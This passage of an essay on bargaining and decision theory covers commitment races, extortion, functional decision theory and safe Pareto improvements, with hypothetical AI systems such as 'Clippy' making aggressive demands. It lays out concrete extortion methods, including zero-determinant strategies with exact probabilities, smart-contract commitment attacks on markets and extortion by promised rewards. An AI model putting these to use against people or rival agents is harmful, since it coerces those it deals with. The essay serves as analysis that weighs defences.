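An agent could avoid the crash by finding out what the other side demands before making its own demand. But if B knows that A will read its demand and adapt, B gets 60 and A gets 40, so each side would rather have its own demand read first. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* treats this as the central problem, because an agent that waits until it knows the other's demand has given up its chance to influence that demand. If both sides act on this, neither looks, and they play Chicken without knowing what the other has demanded.

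Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked on decision theory for AI, points out that an agent learns something about a rival's likely commitment just by thinking about the rival's incentives, which makes this information hard to avoid. An agent worried about losing bargaining power may therefore stop thinking early, while its understanding of the rival is still crude.

One safeguard is a promise to withdraw if both sides press their demands. If only A makes the promise, B always presses and A always ends up with 40. If both make it, the outcome depends on what they withdraw to. Suppose they agree that when both press, they will stop short of fighting and take 30 each. This is the same as setting *C* to −30 instead of 100, and it raises the threshold for pressing from 1/15 to 1/2. In the randomising equilibrium, each side now presses half the time, and they clash in one meeting out of four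 instead of one in 225. Because a clash is less harmful, both sides press more often, and each side's average payoff falls from 49.3 to 45.

The safeguard has also removed the −100 outcome. That is a good exchange for anyone mainly concerned with preventing the worst conflicts, but the players themselves may not agree to it. Work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, partly aims to design safeguards that don't raise demands in this way.

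### What economists found about mutual commitment

Economists modelled this struggle formally long before the debate about AI. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) builds on Schelling's idea that bargainers try to bind themselves to favourable positions. In the model, both sides decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment, and each learns only afterwards how hard it would be to back down. Each may hope that the other will turn out to be the one able to do so. If backing down proves too hard for both, they reach an impasse, which can happen in equilibrium even between rational bargainers.

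Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found that conflict can be the only reasonable prediction when two bargainers can each try, at a small cost, to commit to a demand. If attempts always succeed, one side may take everything while the other doesn't try to commit, because it would bear the cost and gain nothing against a rival who is certain to be committed. Their method also allows another outcome, in which conflict is likely. But if each attempt succeeds only with probability *q*, both sides try to commit to taking the whole surplus, and conflict follows with probability *q*².

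When attempts to commit can fail, a bargainer may gain by trying to commit even if the rival is trying too. Suppose two bargainers are dividing $100. Each can pay $1 to try to commit to taking everything, and the attempt works 90% of the time. They split the money evenly if neither is committed and get nothing if both are. Against a rival who tries, a bargainer who doesn't try gets $50 the 10% of the time the rival fails, or $5 on average. One who does try has a 9% chance of getting $100 and a 1% chance of getting $50, which averages $8.50 after the cost. So both try, they fail to agree 81% of the time, and each averages $8.50 instead of the $50 they would have had if neither had tried.

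This result relies on conflict being no worse than surrender. A bargainer who gives in to a demand for everything gets nothing, the same as if bargaining breaks down. In the demand game, by contrast, surrender brings 40 and conflict −100. If the players could attempt to bind themselves to pressing, without a penalty for trying, both would attempt it only if attempts worked less than one time in 15. This is somewhat reassuring about catastrophic war, which is usually far worse than giving in. It is less reassuring when the demand is so extreme that surrender is nearly as bad as fighting, and an agent free to choose its demand has some reason to make it large.

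### Commitment attacks with smart contracts

Some of these commitment devices already exist in commerce. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It can hold money and act for whoever set it up, and anyone can inspect it. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model such a contract as a move in which a player removes some of its own later options. The contract can commit its owner to act irrationally in certain situations, so that others believe a threat they would otherwise dismiss.

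In this model, setting up a contract first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always choose an empty contract that commits it to nothing. With two contracts, the first can depend on what the second does, so the player who commits first (the leader) can punish the other (the follower) for choosing the wrong strategy. In one small example, the leader's best contract gives both players an infinitely bad outcome unless the follower picks the option that gives the leader 1 and the follower -1, so the follower picks it.

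Later work turns this into attacks on markets. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) examines a simple sale with several sellers and one buyer, in which a seller's commitment can depend on what another seller has committed to. Suppose two sellers have no costs and the buyer would pay up to 10 dollars. Ordinary competition pushes the price towards zero. But the first seller can commit by contract to charge 9 dollars if the second has committed to charge 10, and to give the goods away otherwise. The second seller makes no sales in either case, so a small payment is enough to get it to agree, and the buyer pays 9 dollars. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) raises the same concern about auctions and the rules that set fees on blockchains.

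The harm in these examples is one-sided deals rather than a crash. A ledger puts contracts in a public order, so the second player can see what is already in force. This makes Schelling's crossing letters less likely, if players check the ledger before they commit. But the combined effect of the contracts can still be hard to work out. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for finding the result when there are two contracts and the players can see every move. With no limit on the number of contracts, computer scientists expect that no efficient general method exists. Players in a crowded market might then bind themselves without any practical way of knowing what they have agreed to.

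The same research could help defenders. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* uses the term "Stackelberg resilience" for a game's ability to withstand such commitments, and *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies which games have this property in general. A market designer who knew the answer could choose rules that leave an attacker nothing to gain, but until then the published attacks are available to everyone.

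### Demanding a fair share

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of functional decision theory, thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet a committed opponent. He proposes that an agent instead decide what is fair and make sure that nobody profits from demanding more. If two parties are dividing 10 dollars and the agent considers an even split fair, it accepts a demand for 6 with a probability just under 5/6. The other side then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars on average, which is less than it would have got by asking for 5. In general, if the other side demands *D*, which is more than its fair share *F*, the agent accepts with a probability just under *F*/*D*. Committing earlier doesn't help the other side, because the agent responds the same way whenever the demand is made.

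Under this policy, an agent that accepts an offer of 4 five times out of six averages 3.33 instead of 4, and one potential deal in six fails. The agent needs to refuse less often when conflict is more destructive. In the demand game, it can bring a committed presser's average below 50 by yielding with a probability just under (50 + *C*)/(60 + *C*). That means refusing about one time in 16 if *C* is 100, and less than one time in 100 if *C* is 1,000.

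Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the *Responses* essay, agrees that fair demands are generally less risky, but doesn't think this settles the matter. The policy works if the other side chooses its demand in response to it. But the agent itself refuses to respond to the other side's demand, to avoid being exploited, and the other side may refuse for the same reason. The other side may have calculated that most agents will comply with an unconditional demand, and committed to one before learning that it would face this agent. The policy would also work if practically all powerful agents adopted it, but DiGiovanni sees no good reason to expect that. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent bargains with, so agents with different histories may learn to bargain differently, even if they all use the same decision theory.

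Agents that do adopt the policy still need to agree on what is fair. In the example of the 100 fields, A and B are both trying to be fair, but A thinks it should get 67 and B thinks A should get 50. When A asks for 67, B accepts about 75% of the time, so about one meeting in four ends in conflict.

Soto objects that an opponent can use the same trick on the agent's standard of fairness, punishing the agent in proportion to how far that standard is from the opponent's own. If the agent responds to incentives, it will change its standard. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently smart agents will refuse to reward an opponent for trying to be one step more sophisticated than they are. Soto accepts that an agent could do this but sees no reason why most would, since a preference for refusing in such cases is already an idea about fairness that others might not share.

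Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that the race to commit first has a good solution even in principle. He says he has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others got stuck at roughly the same place. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai does not see how to generalize this into a decision theory. He considers it just as plausible that every agent tries to win the race as cleverly as it can, with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky's policy is a sound response to opponents who will adapt to it, but it is unproven against opponents who have already committed.

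### Conceding step by step

Yudkowsky has also proposed a way for agents to settle when they honestly disagree about fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, he considers two agents who play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, while the other thinks the fair result is (11, 13), with 13 for itself. If the first agent gives in, it encourages others to develop self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can safely accept (10, 11), because the other agent then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to (12, 12). Both agents get less than they consider fair, but more than the 8 they would get by never cooperating.

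The general rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under the fair one. An agent prepares a series of concessions, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), in which each step is worse for both. The other agent does the same from its own starting point. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two series should meet before open conflict. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes it considers free of exploitation.

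Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, suggested in reply that each side could receive the share that the other side thinks it deserves. In the example this gives (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). With the fields, A would get the 50 that B thinks it deserves, B would get the 33 that A thinks it deserves, and 17 would lie idle, which is much better than a war. However, B's own share no longer depends on B's standard. B could announce that A deserves only 10 fields, and A would get 10 while B still got 33. Commenters pointed out that this lets each side threaten the other without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version avoids the problem because a side that exaggerates always loses something, but more goes to waste.

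DiGiovanni accepts that two agents who adopt the procedure avoid conflict without rewarding greed, but he doubts that both will adopt it. He imagines an AI system called Friendly, which shares human values, and another called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and doesn't mind conflict very much. It reasons that if it joins, Friendly will know that the worst kind of conflict is ruled out and will make a bolder demand, so Clippy stays out. This is the problem with the promise to withdraw, from the perspective of a player who expects to win.

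Friendly could commit to demanding no more with the procedure than it would have without it. But to trust that commitment, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly *would* have done in circumstances that never arose. DiGiovanni expects this to be harder than checking an ordinary promise, and thinks agents may need to establish such credibility early. DiGiovanni also suspects that Clippy's confidence would be mistaken, and a less confident Clippy would have more reason to join.

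### Updateless agents

An updateless agent can study its opponent for as long as it likes and then act on the policy that looked best before it learned anything, so it might seem to have no reason to hurry. If it overlooked some reasonable way to divide the stakes, it can still take that division into account later, at least in versions of the theory that allow for new ideas. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent commitments that are merely ill-considered, if the agent can follow such a policy when it matters and can prove to others that it does.

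Two agents that both reason well can still clash. Each may conclude from its starting beliefs that it should not let its demand depend on the other's. They are then in the same position as agents who know nothing about each other's demands, and both will make aggressive demands if each is confident enough that the other will yield. Abram Demski, who has worked on the theory of updateless agents, describes such an agent as wanting to move first in every game and also to know how everyone else will react, which is impossible for two agents in the same game.

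In a comment on Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky says that updateless agents have no need to avoid information, because they can learn everything and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees but says that his problem remains. An updateless agent must still decide in advance whether its action should depend on what it learns about the other side. If it does, the agent can avoid conflict but others may exploit it, whereas if it doesn't, the agent keeps its bargaining power but risks conflict. The choice depends on the agent's starting beliefs, and agents with different beliefs can choose policies that clash.

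A reader proposed a compromise in which an agent updates on what it calculates but not on what it observes, so that thinking would never be dangerous. The reader accepted that such an agent would do worse in some unusual situations. Soto replied that others may not adopt the compromise, since an agent that lets its rivals do the thinking could still hope to take advantage of them. Like fair demands and stepwise concessions, the compromise would work if everyone adopted it.

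### Whether superintelligence would solve it

Soto gives a reason to be cautious about leaving this problem to future AI systems, even if they are much better at game theory than people. As a system becomes more capable, beating a human at Go gets easier, but beating a copy of itself does not. Bargaining between highly capable agents may be more like playing against a copy. As the agents improve, they find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to gain a little at each other's expense. Soto's comparison does not show which of these improves faster, and the question remains open. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would come to coordinate easily and avoid commitment races.

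*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that the time pressure in Kokotajlo's argument is an illusion. It said that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it binds itself before it examines the other side's commitment. The agent can also choose a commitment that limits the damage if the two sides' demands conflict. In the essay's example, two sides divide a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. To punish the other's greed, each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each loss triggers a smaller one, and both sides soon settle at 47%, only 3 points less than an even split would have given them.

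The same rule leaves both sides with much less when their demands overlap by more. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two thirds, each gets nothing. The essay's answer is that superintelligent agents will guess each other's commitments well enough to avoid large overlaps. This is close to assuming the conclusion, since the worry was that they might not.

The author soon lost confidence in the essay. A day after publishing it, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might be unable to think clearly about its own commitment without also imagining the other side's. Three days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent can add an exception to its commitment that lets it yield to any opponent that committed to an extreme demand without foreseeing the exception. This seems to have no downside, because the exception can't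 have encouraged an opponent that didn't know about it, and it avoids a pointless fight. But if agents add it, blind and extreme demands succeed again. The author still thought the scheme could stop small overlaps from growing into disasters, which is useful but a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

### Whether it helps agents to know about the race

Kokotajlo has since become fairly optimistic, because an agent that understands commitment races can see that being a bully and a coward is a bad position. It therefore has a reason to become an agent that others can't bully, for instance by adopting a firm rule against letting anyone exploit it. The more agents do this, the less a commitment to press is worth. In the demand game with *C* = 100, an agent that commits to pressing does worse than one that settles for 50 if more than one opponent in 16 refuses to yield.

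This depends on would-be bullies knowing roughly how many such opponents there are. A bully that committed early because it believed nearly everyone yields will fight those who don't. DiGiovanni adds that the other side can reason the same way. An agent might adopt an equally firm rule against compromising because it thinks compromise would weaken its bargaining power. Kokotajlo concedes that refusing to be exploited can't protect an agent from opponents who will hurt it anyway, though both writers expect such opponents to be uncommon.

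Partial understanding is also dangerous. In his original essay, Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless. He was later glad that he could not make the resolution binding. An AI system able to bind itself could make the same mistake permanently. Kokotajlo worries that a young system might pick up the usual textbook theories of rational choice, conclude that it should race to commit first, and do so before it learned anything better. Dai is also unsure that learning from people would help, because he thinks people handle threats badly, and a system that imitated or deferred to them would do about as badly.

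Kokotajlo suggests that such a system begin with a modest commitment about what to think about. It would keep studying bargaining in general, but put off working out what particular rivals are likely to demand until it had found and adopted a strategy with good properties. DiGiovanni likewise favours leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems, as long as people set up safeguards against clashing demands before those systems start making binding commitments.

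## Extortion and the policy of refusing it

Someone may still threaten an agent that has a firm rule against letting others exploit it. How well the rule protects the agent depends on what the threatener stands to gain or lose and on what the threatener knows about the rule.

### When a threat pays

Baumann gives a simple example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each have 10,000 dollars. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her 500 dollars. She threatens to press it unless he sends her 1,000 dollars.

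| | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Bob pays** | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| **Bob refuses and Alice presses the button** | 9,500 | 0 |

Suppose Alice carries out every threat that Bob refuses. If he gives in with probability *p*, she expects to gain 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. If Bob thinks Alice will press the button with probability *s*, he expects to lose 10,000*s* by refusing, so paying is better for him when *s* is above 10%. Alice can therefore profit from threats that most targets refuse, and Bob may have reason to pay even if she is probably bluffing.

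Baumann expects extortion to work well only under three conditions:

- The threatener can gain more than it can lose. Alice could gain 1,000 or lose 500, a ratio of 2. If the button cost her 5,000, the ratio would be 0.2, and she would need Bob to give in more than five times out of six.
- Giving in costs the target less than the further loss it would suffer if the threatener carried out the threat. For Bob these are 1,000 and 9,000, a ratio of about 0.11. If Alice demanded 9,000, the ratio would be 9 and Bob would have little reason to pay.
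- The threat hurts the target more than it hurts the threatener. Alice's button does 20 times as much damage to Bob as to her.

These are rules of thumb, and Baumann does not prove them. Alice could demand anything between 500 and 5,000 dollars under these tests. When the demand is for money, which is worth the same to both, the third condition follows from the other two. It becomes a separate test when the concession benefits the threatener much more than it harms the target.

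Each condition suggests a defence. Criminal penalties for extortion give the threatener more to lose. People can hold wealth in forms that an extortionist can't use. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, Alice could threaten to erase it from his memory, but he would have nothing to give her. Hiding what one cares about makes it harder for an extortionist to find an effective threat. Baumann also sees promise in surrogate goals, which are meant to draw threats away from what an agent really values. An extortionist could use the same conditions to choose targets and set demands, though experienced extortionists probably know most of this already.

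Another defence is a counterthreat. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it in retaliation, carrying out her threat costs Alice 2,500 dollars, so the threat is now worth making only if he gives in more than five times out of seven. But if both press their buttons anyway, they destroy 13,500 dollars instead of 10,500 and leave Bob in debt. Baumann also warns that other people may not be able to tell preparations for a counterthreat from preparations for a threat.

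### A refusal the threatener can foresee

If Alice knows that Bob will refuse, she has no reason to threaten him, because the threat would gain her nothing and carrying it out would cost her 500 dollars. Bob doesn't have to refuse every time. As with Yudkowsky's policy on unfair demands, he only has to make the attempt unprofitable on average, which here means giving in less than a third of the time. A reputation for refusing also discourages further demands. If paying Alice encouraged nine more people to demand 1,000 dollars each, paying all ten would cost Bob as much as the button.

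Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional decision theory (FDT) gives an agent this protection automatically. In one of their cases, a blackmailer has information that would ruin both her and her target. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop it herself, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the target to pay.

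When the blackmail letter arrives, CDT and EDT agents pay, because losing 1,000 dollars is better than losing 1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she can safely blackmail them. An FDT agent instead compares what would happen under each policy. The blackmailer starts the program only if she foresees that the agent will pay, so a policy of paying loses 1,000 dollars and a policy of refusing loses nothing. The FDT agent therefore refuses, and never receives a letter.

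Decision theory might also make some agents less willing to threaten others. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent could reason that, before it knew its position, it was as likely to become the target as the threatener. A successful threat by Alice only moves 1,000 dollars from one side to the other, while a failed threat that she carries out destroys 10,500, so to an agent that could end up on either side, a policy of threatening is at best worth nothing on average. But the argument requires the agent's decision to be strongly correlated with those of other possible extortionists, and nobody knows how common that would be.

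Knowing a target's decision theory can also help an extortionist. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars only if the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound, but the payment does nothing about termites. If the chance of an infestation is 1%, an agent who would pay receives the letter 99% of the time and wastes 990 dollars on average. CDT and FDT agents refuse and waste nothing. A good enough predictor who learned that an agent follows EDT could collect from it repeatedly, but a designer who knew of the trick could build the agent differently.

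### Threateners who can't see the policy, or don't care

A policy of refusing extortion protects a target only if the threatener knows that this target will refuse. Suppose Alice can threaten 100 people in Bob's position and knows how many would pay, but not which ones. She must threaten all of them or none, and she carries out the threat against everyone who refuses.

| Targets who would pay | Alice's profit from threatening all 100 | Targets who lose everything |
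|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 70 | 55,000 | 30 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 60 |
| 34 | 1,000 | 66 |
| 33 | −500, so she makes no threats | 0 |

With 40 payers, Alice makes 10,000 dollars by destroying 600,000 dollars of other people's money. The 60 who refuse are right that extortion would stop if everyone did the same, but they still lose everything. Each new refuser adds to the destruction until fewer than a third of people would pay, and then it ends entirely. So teaching a few people to refuse may be worse than teaching nobody, even though teaching enough of them protects everyone, including those who would still pay. The cut-off is sharp because Alice knows exactly how many people would pay. If she overestimated that number, the destruction would continue for a while after the share of payers fell below a third.

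Each target also has a reason to let others do the refusing. A target who can't influence whether Alice threatens the group loses 1,000 by paying and 10,000 by refusing. Baumann compares measures against extortion to a public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they contribute. He expects most agents to want such measures as long as they are unsure whether they will make threats or receive them, though perhaps not enough to contribute. An agent confident that it will only make threats has no reason to want these measures.

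Making the policy of refusal visible helps with this problem but exposes the target to a threatener that commits to its threat regardless. Baumann considers two outcomes equally plausible even when both agents can read each other's source code perfectly. The threatener may commit and the target give in, or the target's refusal may deter the threat. He thinks it is unclear which side gains when both become better at prediction.

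Being the only side that can read the other can be a disadvantage, as in the demand game. An advanced AI system might predict people perfectly while they can't read it at all. A person could then visibly commit to refusing its threats, but a human extortionist could also visibly commit to carrying out a threat against the AI system.

Threateners can also make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from refusers 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses 900 dollars on average, and a payer loses 1,000, so FDT still recommends refusing. With these stakes, FDT recommends paying if she makes this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, and no human blackmailer is likely to be accurate enough to stay below that rate. A blackmailer might even gain by making her predictions slightly worse. The target could treat the extra errors as another tactic and refuse anyway,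 but then each side is trying to commit first, as in a commitment race.

### Refusing after the letter has arrived

When the blackmailer has made a mistake, the agent should still refuse under FDT, even while it is holding the letter and knows that the program is running. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT, thinks this is plainly wrong. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, and says that of course they should pay. The supposed reason for refusing is that people who refuse are seldom threatened, but Schwarz replies that this person has already been threatened, and nothing they choose now can undo that.

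He also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better in life. In one of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, which leaves him worse off than a CDT agent in his position, who would not have them.

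One reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand, whereas the man's existence depended on what his father did in an earlier one. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede they have no precise definition of fairness, so it is hard to say exactly which cases the reply excludes.

Schwarz's blackmail case may also divide the theories less than it seems to. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the demand is for $1, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one in a million refusers for payers. Against any ordinary blackmailer, FDT would also recommend paying, so the theories disagree only when the blackmailer is a nearly perfect predictor.

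Another reply separates choosing a policy from choosing an act. Both sides agree that an agent able to bind itself before the blackmailer makes her prediction should bind itself to refuse. They disagree about what an agent should do if it has not bound itself. Some defenders of CDT, including the philosopher James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself now against a choice that will be rational later. Much of the dispute then has little practical importance for an AI system's designer, who chooses the system's policy before anyone threatens it. Schwarz's objection applies to the system's later choice, which the designer has already settled.

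Refusal still leads to harm when a threatener makes a mistake. Suppose a million agents each meet a blackmailer who errs 0.09% of the time. If all of them would pay, they lose 1,000 each, or 1 billion dollars in total. If all of them would refuse, 900 agents lose 1,000,000 each, or 900 million in total, and the blackmailers lose another 900 million. Refusal is slightly better for the average target but much worse for anyone who mainly wants to prevent threats from being carried out. However, paying rewards extortion and may bring more threats or bigger ones. Whether this outweighs the harm from threats carried out against those who refuse depends on how strongly future extortionists respond to what happened to earlier ones, which the blackmail cases leave out.

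### Telling a threat from a trade

An agent can refuse all threats only if it can recognise them. Baumann points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over a trade, since in each case both parties prefer the payment to what happens without it. He distinguishes the two by a "default", which is what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests. A trade makes both parties better off than the default, while extortion threatens to make the target worse off than the default unless it pays.

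Suppose Alice says she will build a wall that would take 5,000 dollars off the value of Bob's house, but offers not to build it if he pays her 1,000. If the wall is worth 200 dollars to her and she would have built it anyway, this is a trade. Bob is 4,000 better off if he accepts, and Alice is 800 better off. If the wall is useless to her and would cost her 500 to build, she came up with the plan only to get his money, which is extortion. The offer sounds the same to Bob in both cases. He will lose good deals if he refuses everything that sounds like a threat, but if he accepts whenever the wall might be a real plan, he gives Alice a reason to pretend that it is, or to make herself actually want the wall.

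Social conventions complicate the default further. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency counts as extortion under a simple definition, because it threatens people who would by default have walked past. Baumann thinks people accept such laws but condemn ordinary extortion mainly because the average person gains from the laws and loses from extortion. Two AI systems from different backgrounds might not share such a convention, so one could offer what it considers a trade, the other could refuse it as a threat, and both would lose.

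### A recipe for exploitation

In 2012, William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson published a method for extorting an opponent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating. They showed that some simple strategies can force an unequal split on an opponent, and called them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof. Researchers had studied the game intensively for decades and generally assumed this was impossible.

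The extortioner wants to make sure that, over a long game,

(own payoff − 1) = *k* × (other's payoff − 1).

The 1 is what each player gets when both always defect, so with *k* = 3 the extortioner's surplus above that level is three times the other player's. To achieve this, the extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the last round. The "change" in a round is the extortioner's probability of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if it has just cooperated or minus 0 if it has just defected. Whatever the other player does, the changes average out to zero over a long game, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation is the same whether counted from the first round or the second.

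The extortioner can therefore choose its probabilities so that the change is always proportional to (own payoff − 1) − *k*(other's payoff − 1). Since the change averages zero, this expression must too, which is the intended relation. For *k* = 3, dividing the expression by 26 keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

| Last round | (own − 1) − 3(other − 1) | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
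| **Both cooperated** | −4 | 1 − 4/26, or 85% |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | −13 | 1 − 13/26, or 50% |
| **Only the other cooperated** | 7 | 7/26, or 27% |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0% |

Against a player who always cooperates, this strategy cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and the other player averages (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses above 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, which is the intended ratio of three to one. If the other player always defects, both soon get 1 per round. So an opponent that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own payoff will learn to cooperate fully, which raises the extortioner's payoff even more. Press and Dyson observed that only an opponent who understands what the extortioner is doing can do better. For that opponent the game becomes an Ultimatum Game, in which it can withhold cooperation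 until it gets a fairer offer.

Research over the next two years made this apparent case of theory helping the exploiter much less alarming. Extortioners do badly against each other. If two of them both use *k* = 3, each one's surplus has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. In a population of these extortioners and unconditional cooperators, the extortioners do better while rare but worse once they exceed four ninths of the population. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and tend to evolve into less coercive ones. They found an exception for extortioners that can recognise one another and so avoid the mutual losses, though they expected other players to evolve ways around this.

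Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2013) used the same mathematics that produced extortionate strategies to design generous ones, which can support stable cooperation. A generous strategy enforces (3 − own payoff) = *k* × (3 − other's payoff), where 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation. With *k* = 2, the generous player's payoff falls twice as far below 3 as its opponent's. One such strategy gets about 0.78 per round against a constant defector, which gets 1.89. A generous player never outscores its opponent, but two generous players get 3 each, and Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies do well in large evolving populations.

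Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2014) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate strategies earned more than every one of their human opponents, but less than the generous strategies did. People punished extortion by refusing to cooperate fully, although this lowered their own earnings too. The punishment is effective because the extortioner loses more than the player does. Against the *k* = 3 extortioner, each unit the player gives up reduces the extortioner's payoff by three. For example, if the player cooperates at random half the time instead of always, the player's average payoff falls from 1.91 to 1.52, and the extortioner's falls from 3.73 to 2.56.

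People are less able to resist extortion when they could lose nearly everything by refusing. Milinski and Innocenti studied this in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, using 540 students in groups of six. Each student started with £40 and could put £0, £2 or £4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached £120, they all kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose it all. The paper classes anyone who gave less than an equal share of £20 as an extortioner.

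If one member gives nothing, the other five can save the group by giving £24 each. They then keep £16 each, while the extortioner keeps £40. If they insist on giving only £20, the fund falls short and they expect to keep £2 each, so giving in is their best response. In the experiment, steadfast extortioners made large gains and fair players earned little. But when too many members held back, the others couldn't make up the difference and the group missed its target. With three members giving nothing, the other three would have to give all their money to reach it. Groups that also faced losses along the way if they fell behind reached the final target no more often than the rest. The study labelled students extortioners afterwards, based only on their contributions, so some may have been merely stingy or hoping for the best. Even so, the experiment shows how extortion can succeed without an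 explicit threat.

### Extortion by offering a reward

A rule against giving in to threatened harm would not cover extortion that uses payments instead. In *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (2025), Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues show how an outsider can extort money from a player by promising a reward to someone else. Their main example is a game in which the players' interests don't conflict.

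| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Both players do best by choosing Bottom and Right, which gives them 10 each. An outsider makes a binding offer to the row player, who must either pay the outsider 2 or see the column player receive 3 from the outsider whenever they choose Left. If the row player declines, the column player does better by choosing Left, which now gives them 11 instead of 10, and the row player gets 6. Accepting leaves the row player with 8, so they do better by accepting. The outsider could have asked for anything under 4, and pays nothing if the row player accepts.

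In a stranger version, the outsider offers the reward to the victim. Suppose the column player's payoffs in the top row are 6 for Left and 4 for Right, with everything else unchanged. The outsider demands 2 from the row player and threatens, if it refuses, to give it 3 every time it plays Top. With the reward on offer, the row player will play Top. The column player knows this and switches to Left, so the row player ends up with 7, including the reward. It would rather pay 2 and keep 8. *Game Manipulators* (2023) described a similar scheme, in which an outsider collects a fee of 3 by threatening to give a player 2.

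Ramírez and colleagues calculate that the first version works in 56.25% of all two-player games with two actions each, and the second in one sixth of them. These are shares of the possible orderings of payoffs, so they don't show how often real situations are vulnerable. Games in which both players already get their best outcome are the most exposed, because both have something to lose. The scheme requires a binding promise and a game that outsiders can observe. Public blockchains offer both, and the paper suggests that bots could search them for victims automatically.

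A known policy of refusal works here much as it does against Alice. In the first example, the outsider gains 2 if the row player pays and loses 3 otherwise, so it profits on average only if the player pays more than 60% of the time. The results also assume that players are selfish, that everyone knows everyone is rational, and that nobody can make a counteroffer or turn down a payment.

The ability to promise payments can make outcomes worse even without an extortionist. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies an adviser and a decision-maker who can promise each other money depending on how the advice turns out. It finds that an efficient equilibrium can disappear once the players can promise payments, even though such promises should make honest advice more attractive. It also finds that simultaneous promises can create outcomes worse than any in the original game.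 The results depend on who commits first.

In the version where the victim receives the reward, the victim can defend itself by refusing the money. If the row player could visibly bind itself to turn down the 3, the column player would have no reason to switch to Left, and the row player would get 10 without paying anyone. To use this defence, the row player has to recognise, before agreeing to the fee, that a gift can be a threat.

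## Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

In the demand game, a promise to stop short of fighting changed the result of a clash from a loss of 100 each to a gain of 30 each, but it also led both sides to press half the time instead of one time in 15. If they could make the promise and still press only one time in 15, they would clash in one meeting out of 225 and average 49.9 each, compared with 49.3 without any safeguard and 45 when the promise leads them to press more often.

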